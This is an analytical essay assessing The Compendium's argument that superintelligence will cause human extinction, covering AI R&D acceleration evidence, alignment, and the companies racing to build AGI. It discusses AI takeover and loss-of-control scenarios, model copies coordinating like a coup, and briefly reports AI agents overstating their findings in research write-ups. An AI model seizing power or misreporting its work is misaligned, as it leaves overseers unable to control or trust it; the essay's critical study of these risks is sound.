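# The Compendium (2024) and its case that superintelligence threatens human extinction

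## What The Compendium is and what it means by AGI and superintelligence

*The Compendium* is an online document about the danger that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi published it in autumn 2024 for readers with no background in the subject. They argue that a few companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do the intellectual work a person can, and that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence, a machine that outdoes humanity as a whole. They say that nobody knows how to keep control of such a machine and that the race therefore has to stop.

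Leahy is the best known of the five. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he co-founded EleutherAI, a group that built openly available language models, and then founded Conjecture, an AI safety research company, which he ran until 2026. He is now US Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent extinction from superintelligence. A later paper on expert views of advanced AI, by Behrens, Alfour and Miotti, lists Alfour's affiliation as Conjecture and Miotti's as ControlAI. ControlAI asks the public to write to their representatives, and its current website, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI. The Compendium is therefore openly a work of advocacy by people who had already taken a side.

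The Compendium was public by 22 November 2024, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, released a podcast interview about it, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024). Leahy said in the interview that the idea was his and that he "roped everyone else in", but that he probably did not contribute the most.

Leahy wrote The Compendium partly to gather the arguments about AI risk, which were scattered across blog posts and interviews. Most of that material also addressed specialists, using jargon and philosophical assumptions that he thought ordinary readers could do without. He had a political reason too. He believed that certain people and organisations deserved criticism that nobody had made openly, because the possible critics had conflicts of interest. His example was the confusion of policymakers in Washington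 when AI safety advocates tell them that the technology could kill everyone but that they should not ban it. He wanted to "drive a wedge" between people who oppose building AGI and people who think it acceptable in the right hands, since the two groups often mistake each other for allies. He considered himself free to do this because he did not depend on anyone for money. That made him independent of the funders and laboratories he criticises, though he was running a company in the same field at the time.

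In the post announcing The Compendium, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues write that most of its points had appeared before, but that a statement of the "comprehensive worldview" behind them had been missing. The document opens with a prologue and a chapter called "The state of AI today". Later chapters cover intelligence, catastrophe, safety research, governance, the people and companies in the race, and what readers can do. ControlAI's *The Race to AGI* makes the same case on a single web page, in nearly the same order, and is useful where The Compendium's own summary is vague.

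Leahy and colleagues call The Compendium a living document, and the recorded changes so far are small corrections. A footnote had compared the $43,000 it cost to train the language model GPT-2 in 2019 with a present-day cost of $20. A reader pointed out that the $43,000 was for the full model, with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, while the $20 was for a version with 124 million. Training the full model again would cost about $250, so the cost fell roughly 170-fold, not more than 2,000-fold. Leahy and colleagues corrected the footnote, along with a claim that the first cluster of 100,000 AI chips was still to come, when at least one was already running. They promised to check a third figure, which put the electricity use of data centres that train AI at up to the yearly consumption of 1,000 American households. By the same reader's arithmetic, a cluster of 100,000 chips draws as much power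 as about 121,000 households. These errors don't damage the main argument (the electricity figure even understates the scale of the industry), but they do show that the numbers were only loosely checked before publication. One author also mentioned plans for a second version, with more ambitious projects for readers who already know the field.

### How a modern AI comes about

Much of The Compendium depends on the claim that modern AI is, in Leahy's phrase, "grown, not written". In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) defines machine learning as enabling computers to perform tasks without explicit instructions, often by generalising from patterns in data. Deep learning, which underlies today's chatbots, does this using neural networks with many layers.

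A neural network is a very long calculation that contains a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a language model, the calculation takes in a stretch of text and gives out a probability for each word that might come next (strictly, each fragment of a word). The weights start out random, so the first guesses are worthless. The training software then takes a passage from its data, compares the network's guess with the word that really comes next, and scores the error. The usual score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right word. A probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3 points, a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, and complete confidence in the right word costs nothing. Calculus shows, for every weight, how the score would change if that weight moved slightly, and the software shifts each one a little in the direction that lowers the error:

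new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error for that weight)

The software repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers then usually train the model further on sample conversations, people's ratings of its answers, or problems whose answers a computer can check.

People write the training program, choose the data and design the layout of the network, but nobody writes the weights, which hold the model's abilities. "Grown" is a fair word for this. ControlAI goes somewhat too far when it describes developers as feeding AIs data and "letting them evolve in response", because each training step is a calculated correction towards a target the developers set.

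Leahy contrasts this with ordinary engineering. Conventional programs become harder to manage as they gain features, and at some point they stall. He retells, only as an illustration, a second-hand story from an online forum about the database sold by the software company Oracle. It is said to have some 20 million lines of poorly documented code, thousands of switches that affect one another, and millions of tests that run for days after every change. He argues that a neural network is even more opaque but does not stall, because developers can make it more capable by adding data and chips. They cannot test it part by part as they would a program, but they can run it on sample tasks, called evaluations, and see whether the scores go up.

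Leahy makes a related complaint about scaling laws, the curves researchers have fitted to show how training error falls as a model gets more data and computing power. These curves predict the error, but not how low it must be for a system to do something like drive a car. He compares them to the work of Victorian naturalists, who sorted animals by likeness before anyone knew about genes.

All this supports only the conclusion that developers can build a system without knowing beforehand everything it will be able to do, and without being able to show that it is free of faults. That is a good reason for caution with any powerful model, but it doesn't establish a risk of extinction. The Compendium's argument for that risk depends on a much more powerful kind of machine.

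### AGI, superintelligence and godlike AI

The Compendium describes three stages and defines the first, AGI, in two ways. At the start of the summary, Leahy and colleagues introduce AGI as "an artificial intelligence that exceeds that of humans". Three paragraphs later, they write that once AI can do all the tasks a human can do on a computer, "it will functionally be AGI".

These are different thresholds. The first requires a machine to be better than humans, while the second requires it only to match them, and only in work that a person can do on a computer. A machine that did every office job exactly as well as a competent employee would count as AGI under the second definition but not the first. However, neither definition specifies which human is meant. No single person can do everything that people can do on a computer, so a machine that could translate Hungarian, audit a bank and write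 a compiler, each as well as the people who do it for a living, would already exceed any individual. Read strictly, the second definition therefore comes close to the first, which may be why The Compendium moves from one to the other without comment.

They use the second definition. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that he defines AGI as a system that can do everything a human could at a computer. His practical test is whether the system could take the place of a senior engineer or a manager, with no modifications, and do the job. In November 2024 he thought ChatGPT could do many of his own tasks as a chief executive but not all of them. He expected the rest to be automated one by one, because he regards intelligence as a collection of smaller tasks with no magic ingredient. The restriction to computers excludes plumbing and surgery but includes AI research, the occupation that matters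 most to the argument.

Superintelligence (ASI) is the next stage, though the summary doesn't define it. ControlAI describes ASI as surpassing humanity's collective intelligence, and Leahy likewise speaks of a system smarter than all of humanity. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an introduction to extinction risk by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, define ASI as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. They compare AI with humans one capacity at a time, whereas Leahy compares it with the whole species combined. He suggests picturing the United States government as a single mind, smarter than everyone on the planet.

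Nobody can measure the combined intelligence of humanity, and The Compendium itself says that humanity lacks a formal theory of intelligence. One could in principle test a machine on a list of computer tasks and declare it AGI, but no comparable test exists for superintelligence as The Compendium defines it. That definition is more useful for describing a balance of power than for setting a testable threshold.

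The last stage, which Leahy and colleagues call godlike AI, is explicitly about power. They write that AI will go on to levels at which it "is best described as a god compared to humans", and that people will then be powerless to control it. ControlAI adds that such systems would shape matter and energy in ways that make human engineering look feeble. The boundary between superintelligence and godlike AI is never quite clear. In the interview, Leahy says humanity loses control of the future as soon as an ASI without human values exists, even if AI has not reached a further stage.

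The field calls that condition about values alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend and value. Leahy argues that once an ASI exists, it decides what happens next, so human wishes can affect the future only through the ASI. For him, solving alignment means making sure that they do. On this view, training a chatbot to be polite hardly counts as progress. He thinks that fixing a bug in a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, comes closer, because a compiler at least connects what a person asks for to what the machine does. ControlAI defines alignment even more broadly, as a harder version of the old problem of getting companies and governments to serve citizens. It includes working out what people value and what to do when their values conflict. Readers who think alignment means only getting one system to follow its user's instructions,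 a far smaller task, will find the authors' pessimism hard to understand.

### Which stage the danger belongs to

The Compendium warns of the extinction risks of AGI and calls on humanity to oppose the race to build it. Leahy holds that no private corporation should build AGI in the foreseeable future, and that humanity should decide democratically whether anyone ever should. Yet in the sequence The Compendium sets out, the danger of extinction comes from systems later than AGI, which reshape the world while indifferent to human fate. An AGI that has only just matched office workers is a long way from that. Leahy blurs this distinction when he talks, and says at one point that AGI kills everybody.

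Elsewhere the same people use other terms for the AI they warn about. On the front page of The Compendium, Leahy and colleagues warn of "smarter-than-human AIs" and don't mention AGI. ControlAI writes that godlike AI must not be built, while its current campaign is against superintelligence. Behrens and colleagues describe an "extinction doctrine" according to which humanity will probably lose control of ASI. Leahy and Alfour discussed their document on another podcast, in an episode also called *The Compendium* (2025), and the episode description gave the subject as the safety and governance of superintelligence.

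Leahy expects superintelligence to follow the first AGI within about six months, because an AGI could do AI research itself and run in a great many copies. If he is right, AGI is the last stage at which people could still stop, so it makes sense to set the limit there. It would also hardly matter which definition of AGI one used, since matching humans and surpassing them would be only months apart. But if the gap were ten years, or if governments could allow AGI and reliably prevent the next step, a ban on superintelligence would address the danger The Compendium describes. AGI could then be permitted, with whatever benefits and lesser harms it brought. The case for stopping at AGI therefore depends heavily on something like the six-month figure, which is Leahy's own estimate, offered in conversation.

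## The argument from AGI to superintelligence to human extinction

Leahy's six-month estimate is one step in a longer argument. Leahy and colleagues don't number their premises, but their summary and ControlAI's shorter version contain seven:

1. Resources, not scientific insights, limit AI progress.
2. No theory of intelligence sets a ceiling on what AI can do, so people should expect progress to continue.
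3. An AGI could do AI research.
4. It would therefore soon lead to superintelligence.
5. Humans could not control a superintelligence.
6. Nobody knows how to align one, and nobody will find out in time.
7. A godlike AI that is indifferent to people would destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing its own goals.

The first four claims concern the speed of AI progress, and by late 2026 researchers had measurements relevant to them. The other three concern machines that don't exist yet, so readers can judge them only by their reasoning.

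### Resources, insights and ceilings

ControlAI names AI chips, electrical power and data as the scarce resources, which would make AGI largely a matter of spending. Anthropic's experience is evidence against this view. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress means finding better ways to build or train a network, so that the same result takes less computation. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and Kaplan says outsiders have typically guessed too high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as saying that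 much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

Still, insights and resources are hard to separate. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips, and Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some algorithms also bring large gains only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a network design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations might make it 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A laboratory that can afford only small runs could test such a design, see little gain, and discard it.

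So the premise is wrong as Leahy and colleagues word it, but a weaker version holds, in which large teams with many chips find the insights they need without waiting for a rare breakthrough. This correction does little to help a sceptic's case. If better algorithms drive progress, AI can improve without new data centres, and a government that controls only the supply of chips has less control over AI progress than it thinks.

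The claim about ceilings has a different weakness. ControlAI points out that no scientific theory backs the sceptics who say that machines will never automate some part of intelligence, and concludes that the trend towards smarter AI will continue. But no theory predicts continued progress either, so the conclusion rests on the trend alone. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Leahy illustrates how a trend can mislead people who expect slow progress. Suppose AI has taken a century to cover 3 units of a 100-unit road. At its average pace so far, the rest would take over 3,000 years, but if the distance covered doubles every two years, it would take about ten. The arithmetic is right, but the ten-year figure depends on the doubling continuing, which is the point in dispute.

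Leahy would like a real science of intelligence to settle such questions by proving statements like "to drive a car, a system must be at least this intelligent". The closest result he can offer is about sorting. A list of n items can stand in n! different orders, and each comparison of two items at best halves the number of orders still possible, so any comparison-based method needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. For 1,000 items that is about 8,530. Nobody has a bound of this kind for driving, let alone for scientific research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on the trend itself. In November 2026 there was no sign of a ceiling, but the available tests were becoming less able to measure progress.

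### From AI research to superintelligence

The Compendium's working definition of AGI directly implies that an AGI could do AI research. It's more informative to ask how much of this research AI already does.

The fullest evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team spent 11 weeks on the work, examined internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

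The figure of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that the pace has not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear once the data include unreleased models. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

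AI agents did much less well in a test by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to run experiments. The best agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method.

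This early result covers one technique, but it fits with what METR found. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, while Epoch AI asked for a new idea. AI can evidently speed up a research team a good deal before it can replace one. The argument depends on AI replacing research teams, which had not happened by October 2026.

Would an AGI then reach superintelligence in months? A doubled pace is a long way from that. If superintelligence lay ten years beyond AGI at the old rate of progress, getting there in six months would take an average speed-up of twenty. Leahy's case depends on feedback, in which each improvement makes the next one quicker. Suppose the first round of improvement takes a months, and each later round takes r times as long as the one before. Then n rounds take

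a × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months (or simply a × n, if r is exactly 1).

If the first of ten rounds lasts six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the series takes a year. If all the rounds are equally long, it takes five years. If each takes 20% longer than the last, because researchers use up the easy ideas first, it takes 13 years. These numbers are only illustrations, but people who disagree about "takeoff" mostly disagree about r. Davidson thinks that algorithms which work only at large scale do count against a runaway improvement in software alone. He guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish data that would show its size. Until they do, METR's result supports the direction of Leahy's claim but provides little evidence about the six-month figure.

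### Chess, coups and control

The Compendium's argument for loss of control starts from the general rule that powerful entities control weaker ones. One passage, which a reader quoted to dispute it, uses chess to show how large a gap in ability can be. It gives an average player (rated 1200) a one-in-a-million chance of beating a grandmaster (rated 2500) and essentially no chance against the best chess program (rated 3600).

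Chess ratings use the Elo system, which turns a difference in rating, d, into an expected score for the weaker player:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

For the grandmaster, d is 1,300 and the expected score is about 1 in 1,800. For the program, d is 2,400 and the expected score is 1 in a million. The Compendium appears to have given the grandmaster the program's odds, which makes the grandmaster look some 560 times harder to beat. A draw counts as half a point, so the chance of an outright win is lower than the expected score, but the formula doesn't give 1 in a million for the grandmaster. The error hardly affects the lesson, since the average player loses either way.

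Chess shows that a large enough advantage in skill makes the result nearly certain, even if the loser can't foresee how they will lose. It shows much less about power in the world, because chess players start with equal armies, see the whole board and command pieces that always obey. A new superintelligence would start in a world where people own the data centres, power stations and weapons. It would first have to gain control of some of these, or get people to use them on its behalf.

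The same reader objected that chess is perfectly predictable while the world is chaotic, so even an extremely capable AI would face limits. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only about ten days. A commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience* makes the opposite point, that anyone who knows a chaotic system's state and dynamics precisely enough can steer it with a tiny push. In practice, nobody knows a society or an economy that precisely. But this limits human defenders too, and an AI would only have to predict events better than they do.

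Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), object to reasoning from superintelligence. They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and point out that humans owe their power largely to their tools, which now include AI. They expect that even a very capable AI would do little better than trained people at tasks like forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance and human stubbornness limit how well anyone can do. They would focus on restricting what AI systems have permission to do, using audits, monitoring and other ordinary controls. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that enough intelligence can achieve anything. It is less reassuring about AI research itself, where a company can use its newest model long before the rest of society has adapted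 to it.

Readers also argued about coups. One observed that an army could overthrow its government almost anywhere, yet most countries don't have constant coups, even though nobody can read or edit a general's mind. Another answered that coups are hard to coordinate, and that if American generals ordered one, their subordinates would report them. A third used this answer against The Compendium, arguing that people who imagine "the AI" seizing power treat perhaps a billion copies of a model as one agent, when those copies would find it as hard to plot together as officers do.

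The reply was that copies of one model, unlike officers, run on the same weights and so have very similar values, and that a developer can retrain millions of them at once. This seems right, and it removes one of the main obstacles to a conspiracy, but copies with different instructions and information could still work at cross purposes. The sceptic's concessions matter more. He expected AIs to end up with most of the world's wealth and power, though only by lawful and gradual means, and he thought human influence might eventually decline very far. He disagrees with The Compendium more about violence and speed than about who ends up in charge.

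### Why alignment is hard

Losing control would matter less if the AI's goals matched people's. Leahy and colleagues write that achieving this alignment requires "Nobel-prize-level breakthroughs" and billions or trillions of dollars. ControlAI asks for decades of research and trillions of dollars, and says that only a handful of people and a couple of hundred million dollars are now devoted to the problem. It gives no calculation for these amounts. The estimates of what is needed are high partly because the authors define alignment broadly enough to include settling conflicts over values.

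One reader suggested that developers could avoid resolving every moral dispute in advance by aligning AI to a constitution. A constitution already contains procedures for settling conflicts between people who disagree, and for amending itself as their values change. Countries live with deep disagreements in this way, and the proposal makes the task considerably smaller. Developers would still have to solve the technical half of the problem, which is getting a system far more capable than they are to follow the constitution, and to keep following it when it could get away with breaking it.

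Leahy's better arguments concern this technical half. Developers correct a model by rewarding the behaviour they like, and he doubts that such feedback can ever be enough. For example, a dog that has already had breakfast from one member of the household will beg another for a second, because it has learned that deceiving people can earn it food. He also thinks systems must be more reliable when the stakes are higher. A chatbot that does what its users intend 99.9% of the time is a good product, but a system that makes a million decisions for a government at that rate gets a thousand wrong.

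The Compendium grants that developers could solve alignment step by step, but they would have to stop after each new model until they understood every part of it. It argues that AI companies instead take the largest step they think they can get away with.

The Compendium argues that AI is unlikely to help much in closing the gap. It compares humans checking an AI's alignment research to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. One reader found this far too stark. He expected something more like smart scientists reviewing the work of somewhat smarter ones, who must show all their reasoning and pass a wide range of tests. Which comparison fits better again depends on r. The preschooler comparison is fair if abilities grow rapidly, but if they grow slowly, each generation of reviewers is only a little behind the systems it checks.

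Even people who build these systems agree that alignment is unsolved. Kaplan cites "our uncertainties about alignment" as the reason to avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. The claim that nobody will solve alignment in time is much weaker, because it combines a guess about how long the research will take with a guess about how much time there is.

### From loss of control to extinction

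The Compendium supports the last step, from superintelligence to extinction, mostly by analogy. Humans have driven many other species extinct, usually without meaning to, and it argues that a godlike AI would do the same to humans. ControlAI compares humanity to the ants on a site where contractors are building a house.

Analogies like these can easily support the opposite conclusion. As one reader remarked, humans have also created zoos and nature reserves as they grew more capable, and some are now trying to bring back the mammoth. The ants are not a very good example either, because builders destroy individual nests while ants as a group are doing fine. An indifferent AI would cause extinction only if it transformed so much of the planet that nowhere habitable was left. The powers that ControlAI ascribes to godlike AI would make that possible, but an AI with those powers would not necessarily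 use them that way.

The objection about animals is limited because a species in a reserve survives because humans choose to keep it, and most people would not want to live on those terms. Leahy similarly says that people would be like chimps in a zoo, and that the AI would probably stop feeding them. He is also less definite about extinction than the document's summary suggests. He is sure only that people would lose control to an uncontrolled superintelligence, and says they might die at once or hang around for a while.

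Several readers noticed the gap. One wrote that The Compendium was a good overview but gave no detailed argument for why godlike AI would lead to extinction, so a sceptic could reasonably remain unconvinced. This didn't bother him much, because he thought no detailed and convincing argument existed anywhere, but he wanted this stated in the summary. Leahy and colleagues replied that several people, more often technical readers, had told them the same, and that they were working on improving the arguments. Another reader asked more specifically why a small difference in values should do so much more damage as AI becomes more powerful, given that today's chatbots know a great deal about human values and mostly act on them. The analogy with other species doesn't answer this question, because ants had no part in training the humans who build over them.

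A third reader proposed arguing for a weaker claim, that superintelligence would take power away from humanity and might have reasons to kill people. That would be alarming enough, and The Compendium's material supports it much better than it supports extinction by default.

### Whether development could stop in between

The most important disagreement for policy is whether people could build AGI and then stop. One reader who accepted much of the argument thought a literally godlike AI would probably cause catastrophe unless someone solved a very hard version of alignment. He was more hopeful about superintelligence, and still more hopeful about AGI, partly because he expected humanity to coordinate before building godlike AI. Leahy and colleagues want to stop before AGI. So does Aguirre (2025), who argues in *Keep the Future Human* for preventing both AGI and superintelligence and building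 other things instead.

The Compendium says that an AI about as smart as humanity could surpass all human science within weeks or months. Governments would then have to notice what was happening, agree on a response and enforce it in less time than they usually need to draft a law. Noticing may already be difficult. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

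However, there are now concrete proposals for where to stop. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on the error score from a model's first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own curve and warned that the score has drawbacks as a limit. It does not measure what a model learns in the later stage of reinforcement learning, when developers teach it to write code and solve scientific problems.

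In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of each company's chips that goes into making models more capable, with independent auditors verifying how the chips are used. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable. The delay would still be twice as long as the interval Leahy expects between AGI and superintelligence.

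## The evidence on who is racing to build AGI and why

A cap or ban would have to bind the people now building AGI, so it matters who they are and what they want. In their summary, Leahy and colleagues write that "ideologically motivated individuals" drive the race, that Big Tech now backs them, and that nations soon will. The Compendium has a chapter on this, and Leahy went through its argument in his Future of Life Institute interview. He mostly describes people's motives as he sees them and gives few sources, but readers can check the claims that concern published texts and public events.

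### Five groups and three stages

Leahy sorts the people who want AGI into five groups, which he says overlap. Utopists believe that AGI will bring about an ideal world if the right people build it. He puts Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in this group, along with many people at OpenAI, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Big Tech companies want the power AI could give them, whether or not they believe in the utopia. Accelerationists, mostly libertarians, think technology is good in itself and object to anything that holds it back.

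Zealots, a much smaller group, would welcome AI replacing humanity. Leahy's examples are the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber and Google's co-founder Larry Page. He says Page called Elon Musk a speciesist for not wanting AI to wipe people out. Opportunists follow money and power, and worked on blockchain before moving to AI.

The Compendium gives no rule for deciding who belongs in which group. An Anthropic employee who expects utopia and owns valuable shares could be a utopist, an opportunist or both.

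The groups matter mainly for the order in which Leahy says they took over. Utopists started the race at small companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, when racing to build AGI would have made no sense to a Wall Street analyst. Big Tech then provided the money, with Google backing DeepMind, Microsoft backing OpenAI and Amazon backing Anthropic. By November 2024, Leahy thought Big Tech supplied most of the resources and was gradually absorbing the utopists.

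He wasn't sure this was bad. He considered big companies "more evil" but also more predictable, and so easier to regulate, whereas people who expected utopia could justify almost anything that brought it closer. If AGI were far off, he would rather have Big Tech in charge, but he feared that the utopists would convince Big Tech that AGI was near.

In the third stage, states join the race. Leahy says that Anthropic, the funder Open Philanthropy and parts of the policy research organisation RAND were urging the US government to build AGI before China does, a plan promoted as the "entente strategy". He accuses them of lying to the government to get it to race. His only support for this is that the strategy is wrong, which doesn't show that they were lying, since they could sincerely believe a bad argument.

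In Leahy's account, the race can continue without many people lying, because anyone worried enough about AGI to refuse to build it leaves the company and is replaced by someone less worried. For this reason he ignores reassurances from AI executives, as he would ignore an oil company's chief executive on climate change. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher quit in September 2026, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His departure fits Leahy's account, but one of his colleagues then put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, so the company had not lost everyone who was worried. Leahy's description of the utopists explains why that colleague stayed better than his selection argument does, since people who think AGI is coming anyway may want to be among those who build it.

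### The tobacco comparison

Leahy's most serious accusation is that AI companies copy the tobacco industry. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, describes a meeting of American cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. They decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the scientific findings directly. Leahy calls this method "fear, uncertainty and doubt" and says all the AI companies use it. In his account, a company that profits from the status quo avoids arguing with its critics and instead delays by asking for more studies, another committee or voluntary commitments.

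Leahy's main example is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In Leahy's telling, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a line Altman wrote in 2015 about the threat to humanity's survival, and assumed it referred to jobs. Altman supposedly answered, "yes, of course, Senator", and said this was exactly what he had meant.

Altman did call superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He was clearly writing about extinction, and he thought a machine's indifference was a more likely cause than malice, as The Compendium did nine years later.

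However, the reply Leahy attributes to Altman doesn't appear in Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript of the hearing. Senator Blumenthal quotes the line, says that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and asks what his biggest nightmare is. Altman talks about jobs at some length. He never says he meant jobs, but he doesn't correct Blumenthal or name his nightmare. After another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, points this out, Altman says his worst fear is that the industry will "cause significant harm to the world", but he still doesn't mention extinction.

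The most damaging words in Leahy's story are not in the transcript, but his complaint has some basis because Altman was much vaguer in front of Congress than on his blog.

At the same hearing, Altman also suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain level of capability, which counts against Leahy's claim that no corporation really wants regulation. More recently, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for rules that go further than existing law in California and New York, with regular risk reports and reviews by independent evaluators. Leahy could answer that companies propose rules they can accept, and neither proposal would stop anyone from building AGI. But asking for binding rules is different from asking for more research before any rules are made.

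A bigger problem with the tobacco comparison is that AI companies advertise the danger. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* points out that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. Kayser-Bril thinks the industry's method is nearly the reverse of tobacco's, because AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks. Leahy accuses the companies of hiding the risk of extinction, while Kayser-Bril accuses them of exploiting it. Both charges could be true if the companies treat different audiences differently, but they need different evidence, and Altman's evasive answer supports only Leahy's.

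### Anthropic's promises

The Compendium also accuses Anthropic of contradicting itself. It says that Anthropic stated "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress" and then released Claude, proudly describing the model as an advance on the state of the art. One reader replied, correctly, that the missing context changes the meaning. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the sentence explains why the company generally doesn't publish its capabilities research, meaning work on making AI better at tasks in general. It isn't about selling products. The same passage says that Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, held it back for safety research, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller.

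That doesn't fully clear Anthropic, which also promised in this passage to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front of the field, but not at the front, to avoid speeding up the race. The commenter thought Claude was still ahead of any public model when it came out. The Compendium could fairly have criticized the tension between staying near the front and not speeding up the race, but the quotation it chose doesn't show a broken promise.

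The Compendium calls the companies' prevailing approach to safety "reactive" because they wait for signs of danger, whereas other industries have to prove safety first. The same reader was also right to object that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets conditions in advance. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

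The Compendium also complained that companies could amend these policies as they saw fit, and this complaint has held up better. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in April turns some of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

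The old commitment was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund found a footnote, in force from the second version on, that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. The new policy nonetheless describes the old commitment as applying whatever other companies did. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards. Still, a safety rule that a company relaxes when competitors don't follow it is good evidence for The Compendium's view that the race limits what even a cautious company will do.

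### Profit, marketing or ideology

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* attributes the race to build AGI more to commercial incentives than to ideology. Many AI researchers began as idealists, but over about five years AI became an engineering and product business driven largely by some of the world's biggest companies, and the researchers are no longer in charge. Companies now expect AI to raise productivity for society and profits for themselves. A general AI is unusually valuable because its owner can enter every sector at once.

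The sums involved support this explanation. According to The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, OpenAI let current and former employees sell shares, and a little over 600 of them made $6.6 billion, or about $11 million each on average. That much money would attract people with no interest in utopia. But Leahy's account is most useful for explaining why anyone founded these companies before there was money to be made. Altman seems to have had both motives early on. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, quotes him as saying that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but there would be great companies in the meantime.

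AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* focuses more on how talk of AGI serves the industry. It argues that such talk gives AI a "veneer of inevitability" by suggesting that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. This gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the effects AI already has on their citizens. The criticism partly applies to The Compendium, which also tells readers that AGI is close, but does so to persuade them to stop it. However, claims about AGI can help a company raise money and still fairly describe what it is building.

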